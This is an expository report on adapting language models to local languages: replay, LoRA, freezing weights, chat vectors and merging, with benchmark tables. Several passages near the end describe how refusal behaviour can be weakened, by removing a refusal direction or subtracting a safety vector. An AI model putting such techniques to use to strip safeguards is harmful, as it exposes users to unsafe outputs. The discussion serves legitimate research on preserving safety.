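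The evidence from actual localized models is mostly ambiguous about whether they kept their old skills, because recoveries like SEA-LION's in following English instructions took millions of new examples. Even a short relearning test is less conclusive for a skill like coding than for invented facts, because practice on some programming problems helps with others. A fairer test would also give the same short training to a similar model that had never learned to code. If the localized model improved much faster, it had probably kept some of its old skill.

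## How far do replay and restricted weight updates prevent the loss?

Developers try to prevent forgetting mainly by adding some text like the old training data to the new data, or by stopping some of the weights from changing.

The practice of keeping old text in the mix is called replay. Training then minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

L = (1 − *r*) × L_new + *r* × L_old

Here *r* is the share of old text. A step that helps Thai but harms English now raises part of the total loss, so training tends to avoid it. But replay either leaves less room for local text or requires more computation. If a project has enough computation for 200 billion tokens and sets *r* to 0.25, only 150 billion are left for the local language. To keep all 200 billion local tokens, it must train on about 267 billion in total, which takes a third more computation. At *r* = 0.5, it must train on 400 billion,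 which takes twice as much computation as training without replay.

### How much old text a model needs

The best-known early result suggested that a little replay could prevent forgetting without hindering new learning. In *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*, Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022) taught new writing tasks, such as composing haiku, to a model that already knew 50 other tasks. Without replay, the model forgot its old abilities. Replaying 0.25% of the old examples kept those abilities almost stable, and replaying 1% prevented any decline. The model learned the new tasks equally well at every replay rate.

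That 1% is a share of each old dataset, though, not of the training mix. It came to 1,000 examples for each of 50 old tasks, alongside at most 100,000 examples of the new task, so old examples could make up a third of the mix. At the 0.25% rate, they could still make up a ninth. The tasks were also small, and mostly in a language the model already knew.

Two years later, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, tested replay with a change of language. They trained a model of 405 million weights on 300 billion tokens of mostly English text, then on 200 billion tokens of German. With 25% replay, the model performed about as well on average as one trained from scratch on both collections together. When both collections were English, 5% was enough. They advise developers to try several replay ratios in short training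 runs first, because the differences show up early.

In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 6 billion weights on English, then French, then German, with 100 billion tokens of each. Without replay, the 560-million-weight model finished with a prediction loss of about 3.3 across the three languages, compared with about 3.0 at 50% replay. Across all model sizes, 25% replay was a better use of computation than a larger model, but raising replay from 25% to 50% was not.

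Every 500 steps, they also moved the weights nine-tenths of the way back to their values 500 steps earlier, which took almost no extra computation. Combined with 25% replay, this raised the 560-million-weight model's average on three English tests from 66.4 to 67.5. The 1-billion-weight model gained little from the combination.

Replay can also improve performance in the local language, even though it leaves less room for local text. When Elhady and colleagues tested their Basque models on arithmetic in Basque, Llama 2 7B solved 2.4% of the problems before training, 9.6% after training with one-fifth English, and 1.9% after training on Basque alone. But one-fifth English did not always protect the ability to learn a pattern from examples. Scores for that ability fell from 44.7% to 32.6% in the Arabic version and to 30.8% in the Indonesian one.

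### Replay that follows the forgetting

A fixed ratio keeps the share of old text the same throughout training, whether or not the model is forgetting it. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the model's losses to set the share instead. They trained a copy of the base model, called the specialist, on the new material alone. During the main run, each new passage's score is the current model's loss on it minus the specialist's, which estimates how much is left to learn. Each old passage's score is the current model's loss minus the base model's, which measures how much the model has forgotten.

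Suppose the model's loss on a German passage is 2.1, compared with the specialist's 1.9, while its loss on an old passage has risen from 2.0 to 2.3. The old passage gets the next place in the batch because it scores 0.3 and the German one scores 0.2. Replay starts at zero, because nothing has been forgotten yet, and in these experiments it rose to between 19% and 32% by the end. For one NVIDIA model learning German, the software replayed the most vulnerable kinds of web text at up to 2.1 times their share of the old collection, and mathematics textbooks at less than their share.

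The table shows results for German. The two larger models trained on passages selected during a smaller model's run, which avoids most of the computation needed for scoring.

| Model | Replay | German loss | Rise in loss on general text | Fall in test scores, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | none | 1.793 | 0.419 | 10.8 |
| | fixed at 32% | 1.807 | 0.019 | 3.9 |
| | on demand | 1.790 | 0.028 | 6.1 |
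| Nemotron 30B | none | 1.812 | 0.437 | 5.0 |
| | fixed at 32% | 1.818 | 0.130 | 2.3 |
| | on demand | 1.805 | 0.076 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | none | 1.777 | 0.483 | 9.1 |
| | fixed at 32% | 1.753 | 0.027 | 4.4 |
| | on demand | 1.751 | 0.024 | 5.0 |

With replay, these models learned German almost as well as without it. The largest penalty was a 0.014 increase in German loss for the 9B model, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1.4%. Replay also prevented most of the rise in general loss. It helped test scores less, and they still fell by 2 to 6 points. The fixed 32% mix did slightly better on those tests than replay on demand in all three models, so the main benefit of replay on demand is that developers don't have to search for a good ratio. German is also an easy case because these base models had probably seen plenty of it, and training on a language like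 Khmer would change the weights more.

### When the original data is missing

The formula assumes that the developer has the old training text, but most localization projects don't. Alibaba and DeepSeek, for example, have not released the training text for Qwen3 or V3. NVIDIA's Hindi team did have the old text.

The usual solution is to substitute public text for the original training data. Thede and colleagues used NVIDIA's data for the Qwen models in the table. This worked, but replay on demand beat a fixed replay ratio by less on test scores than on loss. They think loss on NVIDIA's text is a poorer guide to what Qwen is forgetting than loss on its original training data would be.

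A model can also write its own replay text. In an early version of this method, *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal* (2024) gave the base model a few examples and had it write more like them. Marek and colleagues found that the examples are unnecessary. They gave a small Llama assistant only the marker that opens a document, and it produced text resembling its pretraining data, including the start of a report on a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code.

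Marek and colleagues used this text to penalize any change in the probabilities that the model gives to all possible next tokens, whereas ordinary replay trains the model to predict the one token that comes next in the old text. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over tokens of *p*_old × ln(*p*_old / *p*_new). It is zero only when the two models give the same probabilities. If the original model gave two tokens 50% each and the new one gives them 80% and 20%, the penalty is 0.22.

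The team then trained the Llama assistant on Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and measured forgetting with three tests of science and general knowledge. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting, whether it was applied to text the model had written itself or to public text made for another model. Ordinary replay of the public text caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model had to learn a second unfamiliar kind of text. The Qwen results show that this doesn't always happen, but they come from larger models. A project that replays whatever English it can find should check that the replay is helping.

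### Better text for old skills

Replay text can be better or worse than the original. The Swallow team had already reduced its coding losses by rewriting the programs in its training data. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) measured each step of that work. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50 billion tokens, 84% multilingual text and 16% code, and changed only the code.

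SwallowCode began as about 41 million Python files. Removing files that would not run or had poor style left 24 million and improved the HumanEval coding score by only 1 to 2 points. The style rewrite described earlier added 7 to 9 points. A second rewrite, which made each program self-contained and replaced slow methods with faster ones, added another 5 to 6. The model trained on SwallowCode scored 17.0 points higher than one given the same amount of training on Stack-Edu, a well-filtered public collection, and ended up better at coding than the original Llama. Similar rewriting of mathematical web pages added 12.4 points on GSM8K.

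These results depend partly on the benchmark. On MBPP, another coding benchmark, the style rewrite lowered scores by about 10 points because the model had learned to give functions tidier names, which didn't match the names in the test program. The team dropped that benchmark. It also avoided the strongest base models, which it expected extra data to improve only marginally. Rewriting would therefore probably help less in a country that starts from such a model.

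Developers can also add question-answer pairs to the pretraining mix. In *Comprehensive Study of Bilingual and Multi-category Instruction Pre-training*, Kodama and Oda (2026) gathered 130 million pairs in English and Japanese and trained four models of 1 to 2 billion weights. They then gave every model the same post-training. Conversation scores rose most as the share of these pairs went from zero to 20%, and levelled off when the share reached around 80%.

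The language of the examples mattered too. In the three models pretrained mainly on English, English scores improved slightly when 20 to 60% of the examples were Japanese, then got worse as the share approached 100%. With only Japanese examples, Qwen2.5 scored 1.03 points lower on a ten-point scale for reasoning in English than with a mix of both languages, but 6 percentage points higher on English arithmetic. The reasoning score is based on very few questions, but the scores of Llama 3.2 and the team's own English-centred model fell by similar amounts. Kodama and Oda conclude that English reasoning needs some English examples at this stage. They also found that post-training added little to coding ability, so a project that leaves code out of its pretraining mix may struggle to add that ability later.

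### LoRA learns less, and usually forgets less

Instead of adding old text, a developer can limit how the weights change. LoRA adds the product of two thin trained matrices, A and B, to each fixed matrix of original weights, W₀:

W = W₀ + γAB

The constant γ scales the change. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, A might have 16 columns and B 16 rows. Training then adjusts about 131,000 numbers, 0.8% as many as the 16.8 million in the full matrix. The number 16 is called the rank, and it limits how complicated the change can be.

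Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared LoRA with full training on Llama 2 7B. After 20 billion tokens of Python code, full training reached 26.3% on HumanEval, and LoRA reached 22.4% even with a rank of 256. Full training had roughly matched that LoRA score after 4 billion tokens. On three English tests of common sense and science, the fully trained model averaged 54.5% and the LoRA model 61.7%.

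LoRA's trade-off was worse on mathematical text. It reached 20.3% on GSM8K, compared with 29.3% for full training, but both kept about the same English scores. Biderman and colleagues found that the weight changes from full training have a rank 10 to 100 times higher than developers usually choose for LoRA. LoRA did much better when trained on example answers, and at a high rank it matched full training in coding.

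Later results weaken the claim in the paper's title that LoRA forgets less. When Marek and colleagues trained a model of 205 million weights on mathematics, LoRA learned less than full training and also forgot more. In the Basque experiments, too, LoRA taught the model hardly any usable Basque. LoRA is better suited to lightly adjusting a model that already knows the language, as in the British project, than to teaching a model a new language.

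### Freezing the weights that English depends on

In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) ran 500 English examples through the American model OLMo 2 to choose which weights to protect. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the signals it receives. A weight of 0.5 that receives a signal of 4 scores 2, so it ranks above a weight of 1 that receives a signal of 1. They then added up the scores in each column of a matrix, froze the half of the columns with the highest totals, and trained the rest on the new language.

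Training used 200 million tokens of plain text in each of five languages (Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo), with no English replay. It started from a finished assistant, the kind of model that lost most of its ability to follow instructions in SEA-LION's continued pretraining. The table gives the 7B model's average scores over the five languages. "LoRA" refers to AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training, and "random half" means freezing about half the weight matrices, chosen at random.

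| Test | Before | All weights trained | LoRA | Random half frozen | Important half frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following English instructions | 67.5 | 45.6 | 66.9 | 62.1 | 66.9 |
| Arithmetic, English | 79.6 | 60.8 | 72.1 | 67.7 | 75.2 |
| Exam questions, English | 61.8 | 58.0 | 60.2 | 59.5 | 60.6 |
| Safety, English | 85.1 | 79.7 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 85.0 |
| Translation into the new language | 20.1 | 30.7 | 19.9 | 29.8 | 31.0 |
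| Reading, new language | 33.4 | 39.3 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 40.3 |
| Exam questions, new language | 30.4 | 32.5 | 29.9 | 32.2 | 33.3 |

Freezing the important half preserved English about as well as LoRA or better, and the model learned as much of the new language as it did with full training. Scores on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, fell by 10.4% of their original value, compared with 49.7% after full training. The 13B results were similar.

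Part of the damage in the other models was that they mixed languages. When asked in English how to care for a wooden table, a model with a random half of its weights frozen began in English and drifted into Igbo. It mixed languages in 6.4% of its answers to one set of prompts, compared with 1.0% for the model with the important half frozen.

The method works without the original data. When Yamaguchi and colleagues chose the weights with Alpaca, a public set of instructions, no score changed by more than about a point. They also left all the embeddings free to change, so a developer could combine the method with the fix for output embeddings described earlier, or with replay.

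There is still a trade-off. In tests on Igbo, freezing more of the model preserved more English, up to about 60%, but Igbo exam scores dropped sharply once more than 37.5% was frozen. The training runs also used only 200 million tokens, compared with 100 billion or more for the national projects Swallow and SEA-LION. Reading scores of 40% on four-option questions are far from fluency. It is unknown whether half a model's weights can hold a whole language, along with its facts and literature.

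Other researchers choose which weights to freeze by their position in the model. *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models* (2025) proposes training only the early and late layers, which convert text into and out of the model's internal form. The middle layers, where much of the reasoning seems to happen, stay frozen. This fits Ahuja and Blevins's finding that most of the damage to Gemma's reading comprehension was in its middle layers.

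### Adding new weights

A developer can also leave the whole original model unchanged and add parts for the new language. *Lifelong Pretraining* (2021) describes an early form, which adds small trainable modules for each new subject and freezes everything else. LLaMA Pro, a 2024 method that Ibrahim and colleagues describe, adds new weights at each update and trains only those. The method in *Lifelong Language Pretraining with Distribution-Specialized Experts* (2023) adds new "experts", sections of the network that process only some tokens. New experts performed poorly when they started with random weights, so the developers started them as copies of old ones.

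A model's English performance can change even if all its original weights are frozen, because English text also passes through the new layers. Sailor2 had added layers and still lost about 7 points in English.

The guarantee is stronger when English text never uses the new parts. In *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026), models learned invented words through training of only the new tokens' embeddings. The loss on English Wikipedia text did not rise, whereas three other methods caused forgetting that grew with the number of examples. New embeddings alone can attach new words to ideas the model already has, but they can't hold much new grammar or knowledge. Larger additions can hold both, but they make the model bigger and more expensive to run for every user.

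### A cheaper trade-off

These methods greatly improve the trade-off but don't remove it. With a quarter to a third of old text in the training mix, or with a well-chosen half of the weights frozen, a project can avoid most of the loss in English and give up little of the gain in the local language. Small losses remain in most of the results, and they may be larger for languages further from English and for training runs of hundreds of billions of tokens. A small model with no spare capacity will still forget something. The methods also often require extra computation, a larger model or months of preparing data, which suits a well-funded national laboratory better than a university group.

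### Would the same methods protect foreign values?

A method that protects old weights might also protect the value defaults they produce. The most direct evidence is the safety scores above, which mainly measure how a model handles harmful requests. Refusals are one kind of value default. In the 7B model, training all the weights lowered the safety score by 5.4 points, but freezing the important half limited the drop to 0.1 points. At 13B, the protected model lost 2% of its original score, and the fully trained one lost about 10%.

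The protection probably didn't come from safety examples among the 500 used to choose the weights, because choosing them with Alpaca gave almost the same safety score. The weights behind refusals may overlap with those behind ordinary good answers. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews several methods based on the finding that a small subset of a model's weights produces most of its safety behaviour. A developer could easily freeze such a subset without meaning to.

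These tests were in English, and a default that survives in English may not appear in the new language. According to *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026), harmful requests in English set off a distinctive pattern of activity in the network, but the same requests in less common languages often don't. A model might therefore refuse harmful requests less reliably in Igbo than in English, even if the weights that produce its refusals haven't changed.

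None of these experiments measured moral or political leanings other than refusals, so the effect on them has to be inferred. A KL penalty applies equally to facts and opinions. If the original model tended to put the eldest daughter's career first in its replay text, the penalty discourages any change in that tendency. Replaying plain web text should protect such advice less, because a model learns much of how it gives advice during post-training.

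If the inference is right, a team that freezes weights or replays the base model's own writing for fear of losing its English skills could also preserve some of the foreign developer's default values, even if it never considered values. A team that wanted different values would have to change them deliberately and lift the protection where it interfered.

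## What do chat vectors and model merging bring back?

Replay and frozen weights limit forgetting during training, but a developer can also try to restore lost skills afterwards by adding or averaging the weights of related models. This needs little computation and often no new data. The Swallow team did it with Llama 3 and AI Singapore with SEA-LION v3, both using weights from Meta's assistants. Meta's post-training also shaped those assistants' refusals and opinions, so using their weights could restore foreign value defaults along with the lost skills.

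### The arithmetic

A chat vector records how much post-training changed each weight of a pretrained model. A developer adds it to a localized model:

W_new = W_local + λ(W_post − W_pre)

W_pre is the foreign pretrained model, W_post is the same model after its maker's post-training, and W_local is the pretrained model after continued pretraining on local text. The scaling factor λ sets how much of the vector to add. Here is the calculation for three invented weights:

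| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| Post-trained | 0.54 | −0.20 | 0.22 |
| Chat vector (post-trained minus pretrained) | +0.04 | 0 | −0.08 |
| Localized | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Localized plus the full vector (λ = 1) | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Localized plus half the vector (λ = 0.5) | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Post-training did not change the second weight, so the local change to it survives. Local training raised the third weight by 0.06 and post-training lowered it by 0.08, so adding the full vector more than cancels the local change. The method relies on such conflicts being rare or harmless.

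When λ is 1, the formula can also be written as W_post + (W_local − W_pre). Adding Meta's full chat vector to a Japanese model therefore gives the same weights as adding the changes from training on Japanese text to Meta's assistant.

All three models need the same architecture, so that every weight has a counterpart. They also need a common ancestor, because two models trained separately from random weights store the same skill in different places. If their token lists differ, the embeddings don't match, and developers usually leave them out of the sum. The maker must also have released the pretrained version, which Microsoft did not do for Phi-4.

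### The first tests, in Chinese and Korean

In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the method for new languages. They trained Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese text and added Meta's chat vector at full strength. For comparison, they trained the model on about 80,000 Chinese example answers written by GPT-4. GPT-4 also graded the models' replies to 80 questions, and another OpenAI model judged whether replies to risky prompts (200 per category) were unsafe.

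| Chinese version of Llama 2 13B | Conversation, out of 10 | Unsafe replies: insults | Unsafe replies: discrimination | Unsafe replies: crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 6.13 | 66.0% | 24.0% | 37.5% |
| Chat vector only | 7.03 | 13.5% | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| Example answers, then chat vector | 7.37 | 7.5% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Meta's assistant, trained on the Chinese text and examples | 6.46 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 14.5% |

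Adding the chat vector alone produced better conversation than training on example answers, even though GPT-4 wrote those answers and also judged the results. The vector also brought back English: a 7B version trained on Chinese examples scored 1.64 for English conversation, while the version with the vector scored 7.04, close to the 7.91 of Meta's assistant. In Korean, a model with the vector scored 6.08, compared with 4.15 for one trained on example answers.

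The main side effect was that models answered in the wrong language. When Huang and colleagues added the full vector to Chinese-LLaMA, another Chinese adaptation, only 21% of its replies to the safety prompts were in Chinese.

Results for languages with less text are more mixed. In *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) compared the chat vector with a method that needs no pretrained version of the model. They trained a finished assistant on plain text in each of seven languages, including Amharic, Burmese and Tamil, merged it with the original assistant, and restored the original embeddings of the tokens that mark turns in a conversation. The merged model was better than the chat-vector model at English, conversation and following instructions. It also consistently beat the original assistant on safety and local-language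 tests, which the chat-vector model did not.

### Merging without a foreign assistant

A developer can also merge only versions of a model that it trained itself, without using anyone else's post-training. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging* (Alexandrov, Raychev and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, branch-and-merge, which divides the training text into slices. Two copies of the model each train on a different slice, the developer averages their weights, and the averaged model becomes the starting point for the next two slices.

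Each copy's weight change consists of a useful part, which the copies share, and a random error. Averaging two independent errors of the same size shrinks the typical error by about 29% (a factor of √2) and leaves the shared part unchanged. The weights also move less, because each copy takes only half as many steps between merges. For Llama 3 8B, the total change was about two-thirds as large as with ordinary training.

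The next table shows the results after training on 82 billion tokens of Bulgarian text and 17 billion of mostly English replay.

| Training | Bulgarian average | English average | Rise in loss on English text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 63.9 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 53.1 | 64.8 | 0.096 |
| Ordinary, half the learning rate | 52.6 | 65.1 | 0.056 |
| Branch-and-merge | 53.4 | 66.2 | 0.055 |

English test scores rose in every run because the replay text included instructions with answers, so loss is a better measure of forgetting than those scores. Branch-and-merge cut the rise in loss by 43%. Halving the learning rate cut it by about as much but lowered the Bulgarian score by nearly a point. In German, with a smaller replay collection, branch-and-merge scored 0.7 points higher than ordinary training, and its English score fell by 2.1 points instead of 3.1.

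The choice of replay text mattered more than merging. When the replay for Mistral 7B consisted only of English web pages, ordinary training on Bulgarian lowered the model's English average from 59.8 to 51.4 and barely improved its Bulgarian. With branch-and-merge, the English average fell only to 54.5. When the replay also included Wikipedia, code and instructions, the English average rose to 62.0 without merging.

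Merging helped more in post-training. Alexandrov and colleagues trained one copy of the Bulgarian Llama on Bulgarian example answers and another on English ones, then averaged them. The merged model scored 57.0 in Bulgarian and 70.0 in English, compared with 56.0 and 67.7 for a model trained on all the examples together. Meta's own assistant scored 46.1 and 68.7. A project can therefore match a foreign assistant in English without using that assistant's weights. The example answers may still have foreign leanings, since 928,000 were in English and only 78,000 in Bulgarian.

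### Adding reasoning to Thai and Japanese models

Developers have also used merging to add skills that the localized model never had. In *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day*, Pipatanakul, Taveekitworachai and colleagues (2025) merged the 70B version of Typhoon 2 with a distillation of DeepSeek-R1. The distillation is Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained on 800,000 further examples, mostly reasoning traces generated by R1. Both merged models descend from the same pretrained Llama.

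Before merging, the developers trained Typhoon with LoRA on about 17,000 English problems with R1's solutions, 6,500 similar examples with the question and answer translated into Thai, and 500 general Thai prompts. The training cost about $120 in computing. In the merge, DeepSeek's model supplied 75% of the mix in the first 53 of 80 layers. Its share then fell steadily to 12.5% in the last layer, because the developers expected late layers to matter most for writing fluent Thai.

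| Test | Typhoon 2 70B | DeepSeek-R1 distillation | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in proper Thai | 98.8% | 19.0% | 96.0% |
| Conversation in Thai, out of 10 | 7.4 | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| Following Thai instructions | 81.4 | 74.3 | 75.9 |
| Mathematics in Thai (MATH-500) | 60.9 | 78.7 | 83.5 |
| Mathematics in English (MATH-500) | 66.2 | 88.4 | 90.4 |
| Coding in English (LiveCodeBench) | 39.9 | 64.7 | 60.0 |

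The merged model kept most of Typhoon's Thai ability and gained nearly all of the other model's reasoning ability. This required both the preliminary training and the merging. The average score across all the tests was 63.9 with merging alone, 59.0 with the preliminary training alone, and 76.5 with both. The same recipe raised a 70B SEA-LION model's average from 52.8 to 74.6.

Two Japanese companies gave their models reasoning skill taken from QwQ-32B, which Alibaba built from Qwen2.5 32B. One of them, rinna, made QwQ Bakeneko by training Qwen2.5 32B on 18 billion more tokens, then adding 0.8 times the difference between the weights of QwQ and Qwen2.5, leaving out the embeddings. According to rinna's *QwQ Bakeneko 32B* (2025), it then used preference training on 1,300 examples generated by DeepSeek-R1. The finished model scored 8.81 out of 10 for the first reply in Japanese conversations,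 compared with 8.58 for QwQ. On a set of Japanese benchmarks it scored 78.3, above QwQ's 76.1 but slightly below the 79.2 of rinna's pretrained version.

ABEJA started from Alibaba's finished Qwen2.5 32B assistant and trained it on about 100 billion tokens of Japanese and English. *abeja/ABEJA-QwQ32b-Reasoning-Japanese-v1.0* (2025) describes how ABEJA then added QwQ's vector and trained the model further. NEDO, the Japanese agency that funded the work, reports that the model's conversation score was 8.669, above a target of 8.278.

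The Swallow Project compared both models with its own Qwen3 Swallow 32B, which had the highest average score. It found no obvious weakness in either merged model, and Bakeneko did particularly well on questions about Japan. The Swallow team concluded that chat vectors are highly effective but work only within one model family. The team credits the vectors with all of the two models' reasoning and conversational ability, although both companies trained their models further after adding the vectors. Qwen3 is newer than Qwen2.5, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

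大谷, 服部 and colleagues (2025) report in *Qwen2.5-32B/7Bの日本語継続事前学習* that ABEJA had already noticed Chinese text sometimes appearing in the Japanese answers of an earlier model made with a chat vector. They suspect that the vector or the data Alibaba had used to train the original model caused this.

### Refusals come back with the skills

The published scores for these Thai and Japanese models measure skills, so they can't show whether the models also inherited Alibaba's or DeepSeek's value defaults. Huang and colleagues tested safety before and after adding a chat vector. After training on Chinese examples, the model gave unsafe replies to 37.5% of the prompts about crime, and the vector reduced this to 2.5%. With the vector, the model answered all the safety prompts in Chinese, so the improvement didn't come from refusals in English. Meta's post-training had changed the model's behavior in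 a language Meta had hardly trained it on.

The refusals may be weaker in languages the model barely knows. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) examines a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals in English. Removing that pattern from a Qwen2.5 assistant raised its compliance with harmful requests in Belarusian from 24% to 99%, and strengthening it lowered compliance to 1%. In Bashkir and Tajik, the assistant complied with about nine in ten harmful requests even without this change. The experiment altered activity inside a running model rather than merging models, but it suggests that a chat vector's refusals will work best in languages that the model represents much as it does English.

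When two models conflict, the one that changed more from the model they both started from may dominate the merge. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small Gemma assistant to refuse harmful requests and another to grade how harmful a medical request was. They then merged the two copies in equal parts, using four methods. The merged models refused 81 to 85% of the adversarial requests, close to the refusing copy's 88%. But even the best merged model was only 13% accurate at grading harm, down from 77% before merging.

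The two copies' weight changes hardly opposed each other, but refusal training changed each layer four to five times as much as grading training did. When Choudhary and colleagues cut the refusal data to the size of the grading data, one merging method lost most of the refusals and recovered some of the grading ability, as their explanation predicts. The other three methods still favoured refusal.

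This result covers only one pair of behaviours in a model with 1 billion weights. If it holds more widely, it matters for countries that try to change values with a small set of examples. A few thousand examples of local moral advice would probably change the weights much less than Meta's or Alibaba's post-training did. Merging in the foreign assistant afterwards to recover coding or English could then overwrite much of what the model learned from those examples. Repairing the model's skills would then bring back the foreign defaults, even if the developer had been willing to change the model's values.

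### Can a developer keep the skills and leave out the values?

The obvious adjustment is to lower λ. Huang and colleagues tried half the vector on Chinese-LLaMA, mainly to stop the English replies:

| Chinese-LLaMA 13B | Conversation, out of 10 | Unsafe replies: insults | Safety replies in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 7.07 | 2.5% | 20.9% |
| Half vector | 4.61 | 47.5% | 99.9% |
| Example answers, full vector | 7.86 | 2.0% | 48.1% |
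| Example answers, half vector | 7.89 | 1.5% | 100% |
| Example answers, no vector | 7.58 | 5.0% | 100% |

Without example answers, halving the chat vector removed much of both the model's conversational skill and its safety. With example answers, the model kept both, but it did nearly as well on both with no vector. In both cases, halving the vector failed to preserve the skills while removing the refusals.

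*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixed the pretrained and post-trained weights of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B in proportions from 10% to 90%. As the share of pretrained weights rose, scores for avoiding toxic text fell, but knowledge relevant to dangerous weapons and hacking hardly changed. That knowledge presumably came from pretraining, so this result doesn't show that a model would keep skills learned in post-training at a lower λ.

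Using a different factor for each layer gives more control. In the Thai project, a merged model with a 75% share of DeepSeek's model in every layer replied in proper Thai only 59.8% of the time. Reducing that share in the late layers raised the figure to 87.6% and lowered the average mathematics and coding score by about 3 points. *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* (2025) describes a method that gives more weight to layers where a model's changes reflect a particular task, and less to layers where they resemble general instruction following. The method improved results both when combining several skills and when removing one. Both methods separate some abilities from others, but neither result concerns moral or political leanings.

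For refusals, a narrower change looks more promising. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) describes a small weight edit along a single direction associated with safety. A direction taken from one model made another safer and left its general skills broadly stable. A direction found with English prompts also raised the safety score of a small Chinese model, Yi-6B-Chat, from 34.6 to 77.8 in the weaker of two tested languages. If developers can strengthen refusals this way without much effect on skills, they can probably weaken them too. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that subtracting a safety vector can remove a model's safety training, but that aggressive subtraction to remove social bias often damages fluency. A single direction may suit a yes-or-no behaviour like refusal better than a view on a topic such as a daughter's duties to her father.

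### An experiment that would test opinions

Tests of merging have focused on refusals and toxic language. Political and moral opinions need a separate test, and Huang and colleagues have already built most of what it requires. They added three chat vectors to the same Chinese model, one from Meta's assistant and two from other assistants built on Llama 2. The resulting models had different post-training but similar conversational skills, scoring 7.03, 6.85 and 7.28.

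A researcher could ask the three merged models and the three original assistants the same moral and political questions, in Chinese and in English, with several paraphrases of each question. If each merged model answered more like its own source assistant than like the other two, the vectors would have transferred opinions. A fourth version, post-trained on answers written by local people and given no vector, would show how the localized model answers without any foreign assistant's weights.

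Llama 2's assistants may express such similar opinions that the test would find little. A stronger version would use a localized Llama 70B and compare Meta's chat vector with DeepSeek's, since an American and a Chinese developer are more likely to differ on politics. DeepSeek started from Meta's finished assistant, so the researcher would have to subtract that assistant's weights, not the pretrained model's, to isolate what DeepSeek changed. Repeating the test with λ at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, alongside mathematics and coding tests, would show whether opinions fade before skills do. The researcher could also do this layer by layer. Merging takes so little compute that most of the work would be writing good questions and collecting the local answers.

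## What does it cost to make a model reason in the local language?

Most tests of localized reasoning models score only the final answer, so a model can do well in Thai even if its entire reasoning trace is in English. A Thai user who wants to check that reasoning has to read English. Developers can accept an English trace and ask only for a Thai answer, force a Thai trace through the prompt, or train the model to write one.

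### Why traces drift into English or Chinese

When models are trained to reason, the reward usually doesn't depend on which language they reason in. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an early version, R1-Zero, that was rewarded only for correct answers and for marking where its reasoning began and ended. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning mixed English and Chinese, the main languages of its base model's training text.

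Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts at a problem in Ukrainian. It reasons in Ukrainian in twelve of them and gets three right. It reasons in English in the other four and also gets three right. As in the Indian project, the training signal scores each attempt relative to the group, in this case the average of all sixteen, so a correct attempt gets +1.29 and a wrong one −0.77. The English attempts average +0.77 and the Ukrainian ones −0.26. Training therefore makes the model more likely to reason in English, even though the reward doesn't depend on language.

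*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) tested this with three small models and arithmetic problems in five languages. The table shows results from before and after training for five of the fifteen runs.

| Model | Language of the problems | Correct answers | Words in that language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ukrainian | 53.8% to 70.9% | 82.9% to 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Japanese | 56.0% to 62.6% | 97.0% to 96.4% |
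| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Thai | 36.6% to 68.3% | 87.2% to 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Japanese | 35.6% to 43.1% | 96.5% to 95.8% |
| OLMo 2 1B | Japanese | 7.2% to 52.6% | 86.2% to 2.3% |

OLMo 2, which was trained mostly on English, switched to English in all five languages. Training on harder problems also made the switch more likely. Qwen2.5 wrote 94% of its words in Korean after training on easy Korean problems, but only 14.5% when the training included harder ones.

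Training on example answers also pushes models toward reasoning in English, since most public reasoning examples are in English, as *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) notes. In *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*, Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2025) studied s1, a family of models made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 assistants on just 1,000 English reasoning examples. The original assistants replied in the language of the question. When s1 reasoned about questions in Japanese, Russian, Thai and Chinese, at least 92.5% of its sentences were entirely in English.

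### Reasoning in English, answering locally

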